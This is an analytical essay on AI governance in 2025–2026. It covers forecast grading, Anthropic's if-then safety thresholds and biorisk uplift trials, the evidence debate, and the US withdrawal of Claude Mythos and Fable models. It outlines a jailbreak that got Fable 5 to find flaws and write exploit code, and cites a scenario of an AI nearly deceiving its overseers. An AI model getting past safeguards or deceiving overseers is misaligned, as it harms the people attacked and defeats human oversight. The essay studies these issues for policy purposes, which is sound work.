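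*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), a self-assessment of the "AI 2027" scenario, found in February that progress on measurable predictions had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75 percent. A critic on the blog Second Thoughts objected that this average relied too much on test scores and data-centre construction. On the measure most important to the scenario, how much AI was speeding up AI research, Lifland and Kokotajlo themselves estimated that reality had reached only 17 percent of the prediction. The critic was right to single out that measure, but it also turned out to be the one that could change fastest. By November, METR's report implied an AI-driven speed-up five months ahead of the scenario.

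Missed dates can still damage trust. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30 percent chance that AGI will arrive by the end of 2027. If it doesn't, the forecast may still have been good, since the forecaster thought that outcome was more likely. But many people will remember only that someone said "2027". Millions of people had already encountered the scenario, under a title that was just a date, when the group added a note to its website in November 2025 explaining that 2027 had been its most likely year and not its median.

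A group that moved its forecast date later after each uneventful year would lose some credibility, even if every revision were justified. Regular updates, scored for accuracy, help preserve credibility with readers who follow them, but few politicians do. An official who wants to warn the public about AI would do better to say "perhaps one chance in three within two years" than to name a year, although the probability is less memorable and probably less alarming.

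### Has any government acted on a forecast?

There is no good evidence that a government has adopted a measure because of either document. In November 2024, five months after Aschenbrenner's essays appeared, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission advised Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The wording resembles his, but the timing does not show that he influenced it, and the commission was only making a recommendation. Katzke and Futerman judged a month later that the idea had not yet significantly affected American military or industrial policy, which aimed at a general technological lead over China. Aschenbrenner praised American controls on chip exports, but the government had imposed them before he wrote.

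According to Rodriguez and Cox, Vice President JD Vance read "AI 2027". That does not show that he acted on it, and he could have concluded from it either that the United States should negotiate with China or that it should keep a larger lead. Better evidence of influence on policy would be a document like the cost-benefit analysis that Reagan's officials used for CFCs, which included a forecast of future harm in the calculations behind a decision.

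Both sides want AI companies to protect their models from foreign spies, so a government can start on this before it accepts a particular forecast or chooses between racing and restraint. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) explains that officials who do not yet believe in superintelligence see little reason to spend heavily on security, but secure infrastructure takes years to build and redesigning chips is also slow. If the AI Futures Project is right that the first superhuman AI researcher will arrive in 2027, a government that starts this work now will not finish it in time.

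## Thresholds set in advance, and the dispute over how much evidence to wait for

People who disagree about when dangerous AI will arrive can still agree on what to do if it does. They can choose a sign of danger now, decide how to test for it, and commit to a response. Then nobody has to recognise an emergency as it happens or be the first to raise the alarm. The argument that AI has no fire alarm is based on the difficulty of doing those two things.

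AI companies have made promises of this kind, known as if-then commitments. Each one names a dangerous capability, a test for it, and a safeguard the company must have in place if the model has the capability. For example, a company might promise that if its model can help a novice make a biological weapon, it will not release the model until it has installed filters that block such help. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds of their own.

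In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) suggested that the US government do something similar. Officials would write emergency plans, choose the triggers that put them into effect, and rehearse them in drills. In one of their scenarios, an AI speeds up its developer's research tenfold, and tests show that it can nearly deceive the scientists who oversee it. Nobody has settled what must happen after such a result, and the company uses the AI anyway because it fears that a less careful competitor will build something similar. Its worried employees don't know whom in government to call.

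A test also has to give warning early enough for people to install the safeguards. Anthropic's first policy called for a margin equal to a sixfold increase in effective computing power, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms. According to the list of changes in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company dropped that figure in October 2024 because the science of testing could not support confident predictions about how large the margin should be.

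### What Anthropic measured in May 2025

The best-documented use of an if-then commitment came with the release of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's policy required stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for any model that could significantly help someone with a basic scientific education obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The policy also required them if the company could not show that a model was far enough below this threshold.

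Anthropic concentrated on biological weapons. In one trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring such a weapon. One group had only ordinary internet resources, and others could also use a version of Claude without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The group without Claude averaged 25 percent, and the group with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63 percent. All participants made at least one critical error.

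Anthropic published these results with the model, along with several others:

| Test | Line set by Anthropic | Claude Opus 4's result |
|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | Acceptable up to 2.8 times the score without Claude; significant extra risk from 5 times | 2.53 times |
| First long virology task | Low concern below 50%; high concern above 80% | 83% |
| Second long virology task | Low concern below 50%; high concern above 80% | 72% |
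| Questions about biological weapons | Matches or beats experts on more than 80% of 33 questions | Beat them on 17 |
| Designing DNA that evades suppliers' checks | A complete, workable design that evades several checks | No complete design |

The model scored above the threshold on one test, between thresholds on another, and below the threshold on the rest. It did slightly worse on the 33 questions than its predecessor, which had beaten the experts on 18 of them.

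The planning trial was also very sensitive to small differences in scores. If the people without Claude had averaged 22 percent instead of 25, the same plans from the group with Claude would have put the model over the 2.8 line. Even perfect plans could not have reached the upper line, because they would have scored only four times as high as 25 percent. The trial could therefore help show that the model was safe enough, but this ratio could not have shown that it was clearly dangerous.

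Anthropic acknowledged that a written plan is a much weaker test than a real attempt, which also takes materials, persistence and practical laboratory skill. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an article for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg question whether such evaluations show how much a model would help an amateur. But most companies had even less evidence. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* listed a trial of this kind for Anthropic and none for DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI or Zhipu AI.

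### A precaution and its price

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the ASL-3 safeguards although it had not determined that the model needed them. In *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told TIME that the company worried about a novice terrorist, someone like the Oklahoma City bomber Timothy McVeigh, using the model to make a far more destructive weapon. Anthropic could not rule this out. It reserved the right to remove the safeguards if further tests were reassuring.

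The main safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that read users' requests and Claude's answers and block a narrow range of help with biological weapons. Anthropic also used more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, because a thief who copied them could run the model without any safeguards. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes one control that limits how fast data can leave the company's systems. Because the weights are such a large file, copying them out under this limit would take a long time, giving the company more chance to notice.

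Anthropic gave no figures for the safeguards' drawbacks. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) refers to "moderate compute overhead" and reports that the classifiers sometimes block legitimate questions, though organisations that pass a check can get exemptions. The safeguards were ready for Claude Opus 4 because Anthropic had decided to prepare them after launching its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, which did not need them. The company shortened its response time by starting before it had a convincing warning.

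Anthropic also made the standard easier to meet. Eight days before the launch, it changed its policy so that the security controls no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders or any employee working under a foreign state's control. It reasoned that a would-be attacker is more likely to trick the model into helping than to steal it, and that few employees could carry out such a theft. This is plausible for attacks by novices. Still, a standard is a weak constraint if the company can rewrite it a week before having to meet it.

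OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025. It applied its stricter biological safeguards to ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

### Why crossing a threshold did not raise the alarm

Anthropic had hoped that when a model reached one of its thresholds, the company could show its evidence to governments and competitors and persuade them to act. Anthropic (2026) admitted in February that this had mostly failed. Its models passed nearly every quick test of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing them was not enough to show that the risk was high. It had supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are already available by the time such a study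 ends.

Anthropic spent money on classifiers because its policy required it to act when it could not rule out a danger. Other companies and governments had made no such commitment, so Anthropic's uncertainty gave them little reason to change course. The policy also influenced others more slowly and less directly. Several companies copied parts of it, and California, New York and the European Union began to require developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks.

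Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks good practices spread through competition for staff. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice had attracted them to Anthropic. After a few conversations, he says, those companies usually become much more interested in the practice. This may work for classifiers, because adopting them hurts a company less than falling months behind a rival would.

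### From a promise to pause to a promise that depends on rivals

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable, whatever its competitors did. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It moves the hardest measures into the second group, partly because Anthropic did not think it could carry them out alone. The company cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which said that security good enough to stop the most capable states was "currently not possible".

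The other reason Anthropic gave was that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. In the July 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic promises to delay in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a "highly capable" model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can already make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are as good as theirs.

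These conditions do not cover a close race against a careless competitor, the case that worries people most. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, but does not promise to. The policy follows the same logic as the invented race between the United States and China in the previous section, where holding back is worthwhile only if the other side is likely enough to hold back too.

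Holden Karnofsky defends the rewrite he led at Anthropic in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He had pushed for it for about a year and thought some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the company dropped its commitment to pause but did not weaken any safeguard already in use. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its word, and that some now consider all such promises by AI companies worthless.

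A promise to pause matters only when pausing would set the company back, and Anthropic withdrew its promise as that time approached. Karnofsky may be right that pausing alone would have achieved little. Even so, governments that want to rely on a company's threshold should expect the company to withdraw it in similar circumstances, unless a law or a contract prevents that.

OpenAI had already made its commitments depend on competitors in April 2025, when it revised its Preparedness Framework to let it relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would announce any such change and first check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Under both companies' rules, one reckless developer can now weaken the commitments of the others.

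### Has a threshold ever held up a release?

Anthropic's policy has another threshold, for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. The company considers it met if AI progress runs at twice its earlier rate, or the company expects it to, and automated research is a plausible main cause. If more computing power and better algorithms together normally multiply a model's effective computing power by 9 in a year, doubling the rate would fit two years of progress into one and multiply it by 81 (9 × 9).

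In February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the version of this threshold then in force, but that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. It clarified the definition in April and revised it again in July. Under the July version, the threshold is not met if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down by as much.

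On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told American securities regulators that it had met the threshold. In the filing, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company based the decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that the statements are compatible, because one concerns a single model and the other where the research is heading. Anthropic had in effect acted on its own forecast, which few organisations in this history have done.

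Under Anthropic's policy, meeting this threshold calls for better security, close monitoring of the company's own AI development, and a published risk report that outside experts review. It does not by itself require the company to stop training or releasing models.

Three weeks later, Anthropic announced a six-week delay, but reports differed on what was delayed. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported that the company had postponed a new model's public release and restricted employees' use of it. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, also described a pause in releases, whereas The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Pushes Back Training of Newest AI Model by Six Weeks* (2026) described a delay in training. Johnson quotes Amodei as explaining that the classifiers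 against misuse "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models need. Amodei said he might extend the delay in January if progress was unsatisfactory.

This resembles an if-then commitment, since a more capable model had to wait for better safeguards. But the company chose the standard and the length of the delay, and Amodei did not say that a published threshold required it to wait. There is still no clear public case of a threshold in a company's framework delaying a release by itself. In 2025 the safeguards were ready on time, and by 2026 the promise to wait for them had become conditional.

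Amodei now wants the government to have this power. Johnson reports that Amodei prefers a law that would block the training and release of new models until their developers have suitable safeguards, with a federal centre deciding when a pause is warranted. Such a law would bind every American developer at once, which would remove the domestic part of the competition problem but not the part involving China.

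### How much evidence is enough?

About a hundred experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, published the International AI Safety Report in January 2025 with the backing of 30 countries. The report describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. If they act on limited evidence, their measures may turn out useless or unnecessary. If they wait for better evidence, a sudden advance may leave them unprepared and make some protections impossible. Thresholds are meant to ease the dilemma by letting governments postpone expensive measures while committing to act later. The ASL-3 case shows the limits of this approach, because the evidence was still unclear when the model reached the threshold.

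Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue in "Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" (2025) that a high standard of proof favours delay and leads governments to neglect harms that are new or hard to measure. The tobacco industry in the 1960s and the fossil fuel industry in the 1980s both called for more evidence to put off regulation. AI companies also control much of the evidence, including test results they need not publish. The three researchers therefore want governments to begin with rules that produce evidence. Developers would have to register their models, report incidents and accept outside assessments, and the law would protect employees who reveal dangers.

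Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are more worried about acting too soon. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025) they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world because people and organisations adopted them slowly. They consider catastrophic loss of control a speculative risk, in that nobody knows enough to give it a meaningful probability. They object most to policies that would restrict who may build powerful AI, because these would concentrate the technology in a few companies, and a failure at one of them could then do more damage.

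They prefer resilience, which means making society better at absorbing harm and recovering from it. For example, limits on a model do little to stop fraudulent emails, because a request for a persuasive message often doesn't reveal whether it is for marketing or fraud. Email providers, however, can scan for fraud regardless of who wrote the message. This kind of resilience is worth having under almost any forecast, and it does not require recognising the dangerous model in advance.

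The two sides agree on more than the titles of their papers suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to collect better evidence, and Casper and his colleagues do not ask for a halt. A requirement to report incidents imposes little burden and would be useful even if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology. The dispute is over burdensome measures that would be justified only by a danger nobody has yet seen.

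For those measures, much depends on whether society could recover. Governments can improve their defences after a wave of fraud or even a serious cyberattack, but a society that had permanently lost control of its AI systems could not. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that slow adoption would give people time to notice problems and keep control. That answer is strongest for hospitals and banks, which change slowly. It is weaker for AI research inside AI companies, which can use a new model the day it is finished. Anthropic now expects the rate of progress there to double.

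### Who decides what counts as an emergency?

Other critics object to who sets the thresholds. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, draw on Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found the study of technological risk. Starr thought that experts in a democracy should estimate a risk and then let the public and its representatives decide whether to accept it. For nuclear power he suggested an upper limit that citizens and legislators could debate: about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the risks people accept in daily life.

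Khlaaf and Myers West say that AI companies and safety organisations have taken over this decision, citing an arms race and speculative dangers to human existence. In Anthropic's planning trial, for example, the company decided, without debate in any legislature, that 2.8 times the unaided score was an acceptable amount of help with a biological weapon. Khlaaf and Myers West also object that the resulting standards are too weak, especially for military uses of AI, where they think established safety engineering would rule out many systems.

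Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) worry more about what talk of catastrophe crowds out. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk, and found many bold claims with little support and little attention to infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. They think regulators should look at how people build and use AI now, since any future catastrophe would have to grow out of those conditions. Their criticism of the academic literature may be fair, but they searched for papers in September 2024 and left out company reports and online essays, where much of the argument about AI risk takes place. The review therefore barely covers the test results and incidents of the past two years.

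These objections resemble the Copenhagen School's worry that claiming an emergency lets leaders bypass ordinary politics. One reply is that if no public body sets a limit, each developer still decides for itself how much risk everyone else will bear. Anthropic concedes part of the point by recommending in its policy that third parties, ideally through national regulation, judge whether developers' safety arguments are good enough.

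Thresholds set in advance could also make the response to an emergency more democratic. A legislature that debates a trigger years beforehand has time to hear from scientists, companies and opponents, and can decide which powers the government will get and when they will end. Without such a law, a president facing a sudden danger will probably consult a few officials and the company that built the model. The new laws in California, New York and Europe are only a partial solution, because they require companies to publish frameworks but mostly let them choose their own thresholds.

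## Claude Mythos and the US government's intervention of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most capable AI models, three days after the company released them. Congress had never passed a law on such withdrawals, and no published threshold required one. According to Axios' *AI+ Government*, President Trump's administration had entered office promising to get government out of the AI industry's way. It changed course within ten weeks of a sudden and visible increase in what AI systems could do.

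### What Mythos could do

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software flaws unknown to their developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tools had tested five million times without detecting the flaw. Mythos also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of a machine. It found nearly all of these flaws without human help.

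Outside tests supported Anthropic's main claim about Mythos, though the company had a commercial interest in the publicity that comes from calling a product too dangerous to release. According to the British AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos succeeded on 73 percent of expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also gave it a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next-best model, and was the first model to take over the whole network, which it did in three of its ten attempts.

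The simulated network had no defenders, and Mythos faced no penalty for setting off alerts, so the institute could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-protected target. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* drew on about fifteen benchmarks and found a major advance in exploit development, the turning of a known flaw into a working attack.

Anthropic did not release the model to the public. It gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic thought that defending the world's systems might take years, while AI would advance substantially within months.

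In the announcement, Anthropic also described Mythos as another reason why the United States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology". The company was therefore presenting Mythos as a national-security issue before the government intervened.

### How banks and governments reacted

On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of several of the largest American banks to warn them about Mythos. In Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026), Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, spoke of "a sense of urgency" and said that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release until officials had worked out what to do. The Bank of Canada met Canada's major banks the same week.

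Finance ministers and central bankers gathered in Washington a week later for the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund. Mythos dominated the talks, though they had expected to discuss the Middle East and government debt, according to The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026). Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, called it "a very serious challenge for all of us". He also worried that regulating too early could miss the target and distort the technology, but that it could be out of control if regulators waited too long.

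This was closer to a fire alarm than anything AGI forecasts had produced. When a treasury secretary and a central banker call bank chiefs into one room, each chief knows that the others have heard the warning, and nobody looks foolish for taking it seriously. The danger was also familiar, since regulators already made banks hold capital against cyberattacks and had staff responsible for that risk.

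Still, many Europeans could not judge the danger for themselves because they had no access to the model. One banking executive told the *Financial Times* that it was "too early to know" whether Anthropic's account was true. But by 15 May, according to CMS's *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026), the Bank of England, the Treasury and the financial regulator had jointly warned that the best AI models were already better than a skilled human practitioner at cyberattacks, as well as faster and cheaper.

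American officials wanted to use Mythos as well as guard against it. The Pentagon was in a legal fight with Anthropic and had labelled the company a "supply chain risk". Yet the National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Pentagon, was using the model, according to Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). Two days later, Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that CISA, the civilian agency that protects American infrastructure from cyberattacks, did not have access to it.

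When Anthropic proposed giving about 70 more companies access to Mythos, the White House objected. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits* attributes the objection to the security risk and to a fear that Anthropic had too little computing power to serve more customers without limiting the government's use.

### An order that Trump first refused to sign

The White House had invited technology executives to watch Trump sign an executive order on advanced AI in late May, but he called off the signing. Binary Breakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026) quotes his explanation that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", meaning America's lead in AI.

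The warning from Mythos led him to sign a nearly identical text on 2 June, but concern about the American lead had shortened the review period. The rejected draft would have let the government have a new model for up to 90 days before the developer gave it to other trusted partners. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the signed version cut this to 30 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14.

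The order, which the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) prints in full, gave officials 60 days to set up a voluntary system:

- Government experts would develop a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities.
- The director of the NSA would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
- Developers could give the government early access to those models and work with it to choose the other organizations that would get them before the public.

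Under one clause, nothing in this part of the order authorizes a mandatory licence for new AI models. The order also set up a clearinghouse for agencies and companies to find and repair software flaws together.

The order's stated dangers are cyberattacks and the theft of American technology by adversaries. It does not mention biological weapons or loss of control. Even so, some readers saw the beginnings of broader regulation. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, argued that the order laid the groundwork for a workable system but failed to make it mandatory. The forum post *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* called the order a fairly major win for officials concerned about safety. The writer opposed it, expected it to lead to licensing, and objected that most employees of AI companies lacked the clearance to learn how the classified system would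 work.

### Treebeard and the exponential

The same month, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to greet another tree. Congress can take several years to act, and in that time, he wrote, AI could go from an amusing toy to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", his phrase for AI powerful enough to transform science, the economy and war. He thought such AI was likely to arrive if existing trends continued for just another year or two.

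According to Amodei, people who warned about AI had for years seen where the trend was heading, but anyone who looked only at what AI could already do saw something like a new consumer app. Anthropic had therefore asked for modest measures that kept options open, such as laws requiring companies to disclose their safety tests. Amodei thought Mythos made the risks undeniable and policymakers more willing to act, but he feared that their first steps were at least a year behind the technology.

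He now wanted binding rules modelled on those of the agency that certifies American aircraft. Independent testers would examine the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government would be able to block or reverse a release, but only because of one of those dangers, and with safeguards against political favouritism.

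Amodei would leave stricter measures until AI looks less like an aircraft and more like nuclear material. But if his dates are right, such AI is a year or two away and a law takes several years, so a Congress that waits for another Mythos before writing the stricter law will finish too late. He hopes to lay foundations for a faster response next time. That could work if the first law let officials tighten the rules without a new act of Congress, much as the members of the Montreal Protocol could speed up their cuts without a new treaty.

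In the essay, Amodei uses both stories that Nathan Sears thought competed for leaders' attention. He warns of a threat to humanity, and he also wants democracies to share advanced chips among themselves and deny them to adversaries.

### Nineteen days without Fable

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. A small group of trusted partners got Mythos 5, while the public got Fable 5, which has classifiers that block dangerous cyber requests.

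Three days later, at 5:21 p.m., the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that foreign nationals could no longer use either model, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

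According to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*, Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. The letter was secret until Bloomberg published it four days later. Anthropic said the letter contained no specific details of the government's concern.

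Much of what the public knows about the cause comes from Anthropic. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could use the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tried could write the same attack code.

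If that is right, the jailbreak revealed nothing that an adversary could not already get from a Chinese model. But Fable 5 had the abilities of Mythos behind its safeguards, and officials may have worried that someone who had found a small gap in them might find a larger one. Anthropic itself thought someone would probably find a way to defeat the safeguards across a wide range of tasks eventually.

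Accounts of the cause differ. The administration complained that Anthropic had not responded seriously to Amazon's concerns, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). An official said the government had first tried to persuade Anthropic to pause the release, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* notes that some people instead attributed the intervention to Anthropic supposedly sharing a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission. Nobody outside the government has enough evidence to choose between these accounts.

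Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review before the decision and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026).

The withdrawal also hurt the people the government wanted to protect. The consultant Camille Stewart Gloster said in Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* that the withdrawal cut short a period in which companies were using Mythos to find flaws and test their defences.

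Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. On 26 June Lutnick let organizations on an approved list use Mythos 5 again, and reserved the right to change the list at any time. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes him as saying that the department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" and to strengthen American leadership in AI.

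### OpenAI waits for permission

On the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch but changed its plan at the government's request. OpenAI said it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch.

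Officials finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. That month, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argued in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the government now in effect licensed the most capable models. He wrote that no single step had created the system, but that OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic, and any later request would carry the same implied threat.

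*What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, had reached a similar conclusion in June. Its author had argued when Trump signed the order that it really established an involuntary system, and thought the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 had proved this.

"De facto licensing" is a fair description of events in June and July. One company released its models without the government's approval and had to withdraw them under threat of prosecution, and the next waited twelve days for clearance. But a normal licensing system tells applicants what they must show and lets them appeal a refusal. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions*, an October analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, that the administration had still not released the framework, so outsiders did not know which models it covered, who had seen it, or whether companies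 could share their models with foreign governments.

The legal basis is also uncertain. The Harvard Law Review blog asks whether a company "exports" anything when a model in the United States answers a question from someone abroad. Before the withdrawal, Just Security predicted that courts would quickly stop any mandatory licensing without a legal basis. Anthropic complied and negotiated, and the controls ended within three weeks, so the episode did not test that prediction.

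### Which danger seemed close?

In June 2026, a wave of cyberattacks seemed imminent to governments. Ten days after the withdrawal, the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (those of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a joint warning, *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), which said "The timeline is not years, it is months." They were forecasting a kind of harm that banks and hospitals had already suffered many times.

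The Commerce Department's order was even narrower, because it applied only to foreigners. For each of three dangers, the table compares what a government that feared it would need to restrict with what the order did.

| Danger | What a government would need to restrict | Effect of the 12 June order |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign military uses the model | Access by foreigners | Barred foreign nationals |
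| Anyone uses the model for cyberattacks | Dangerous requests from all users | Did not bar Americans; led indirectly to a new classifier |
| The AI escapes human control | The developer's own training and testing | Did not limit either, except that foreign employees lost access |

The order makes sense as protection against a rival state. It makes hardly any sense as protection against loss of control, because an AI that might escape human control is no safer when the engineer using it is an American citizen.

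*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, calls the executive order and the withdrawal the clearest signs yet of the "securitisation of frontier AI", in which decisions about access move out of open politics. In the Copenhagen School's usual account of securitisation, an audience must first be persuaded to accept an emergency measure. Lutnick did not take this step, and could act by writing a letter because Congress had given the department broad powers over exports in 2018.

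The government could act in three days partly because it already had a law for keeping technology from foreign militaries. It had no comparable law for stopping a company from training an AI that might escape control, so an official who feared both dangers equally could have acted quickly only on the first. The national-security framing made the danger easy for officials to recognize and let them use legal powers that earlier governments had created for other rivals and technologies.

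Another possible explanation is the bad relations between the administration and Anthropic. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, described the letter as "standardless" and based on disputed facts and personality conflicts. The later treatment of OpenAI suggests that hostility was not the only reason, since OpenAI had signed a contract with the Pentagon and still had to delay its launch. But OpenAI received a request, while Anthropic received an order with criminal penalties, so hostility may have made the measure harsher without being the reason for it.

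### Did it lead to wider safety rules?

Alternatively, Mythos may have made officials take AI risks in general seriously, starting with cybersecurity. An administration that had opposed AI regulation set up testing before release and worked with Anthropic to examine a model's safeguards. In return for a more settled relationship, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models, staff to help evaluate them and computing power for research. Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is. The scale is based on how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how hard it is to discover.

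These arrangements could also help against other dangers. Evaluators with early access to a model can test whether it deceives its operators as well as whether it can break into a bank's computer systems. Anthropic and War on the Rocks both argued that the episode showed the need for formal rules, and members of Congress have since proposed some.

But the order's threshold concerns only cyber abilities, and the NSA applies it in secret. A threshold for loss of control would be better evidence for the wider reading, as would a case in which the government held back a model for reasons unrelated to an adversary. Neither was public before the July incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face drew attention to what AI systems might do without being told. The national-security reading explains more of what the government did in the spring and early summer.

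Trump postponed the order to protect the American lead, and critics of the withdrawal said it endangered that lead. War on the Rocks warned that each unpredictable pause would push customers towards Chinese models that were cheaper and nearly as good. In July, Graylin and Rosenwasser argued in Lawfare that export controls could not stop the spread of advanced AI, and that the United States should regulate it at home instead.

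The controls ended before it became clear how much commercial loss the administration would accept. Lutnick cited appropriate safeguards when he let Mythos 5 partly return, and American leadership when he announced the approval of Fable 5. He did not have to choose between safeguards and American leadership, so it is unclear from the episode which he would have put first.

An agreement with China on loss of control would raise that conflict directly, and the American tools of June 2026 are poorly suited to it. Each side would need some way to check the other's most capable models, or at least to trust the other's tests. The American test is classified and run by an intelligence agency, under a framework that other governments have not seen. In June, the government responded to a dangerous model by barring foreigners from accessing it.

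## The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident and the calls to slow down

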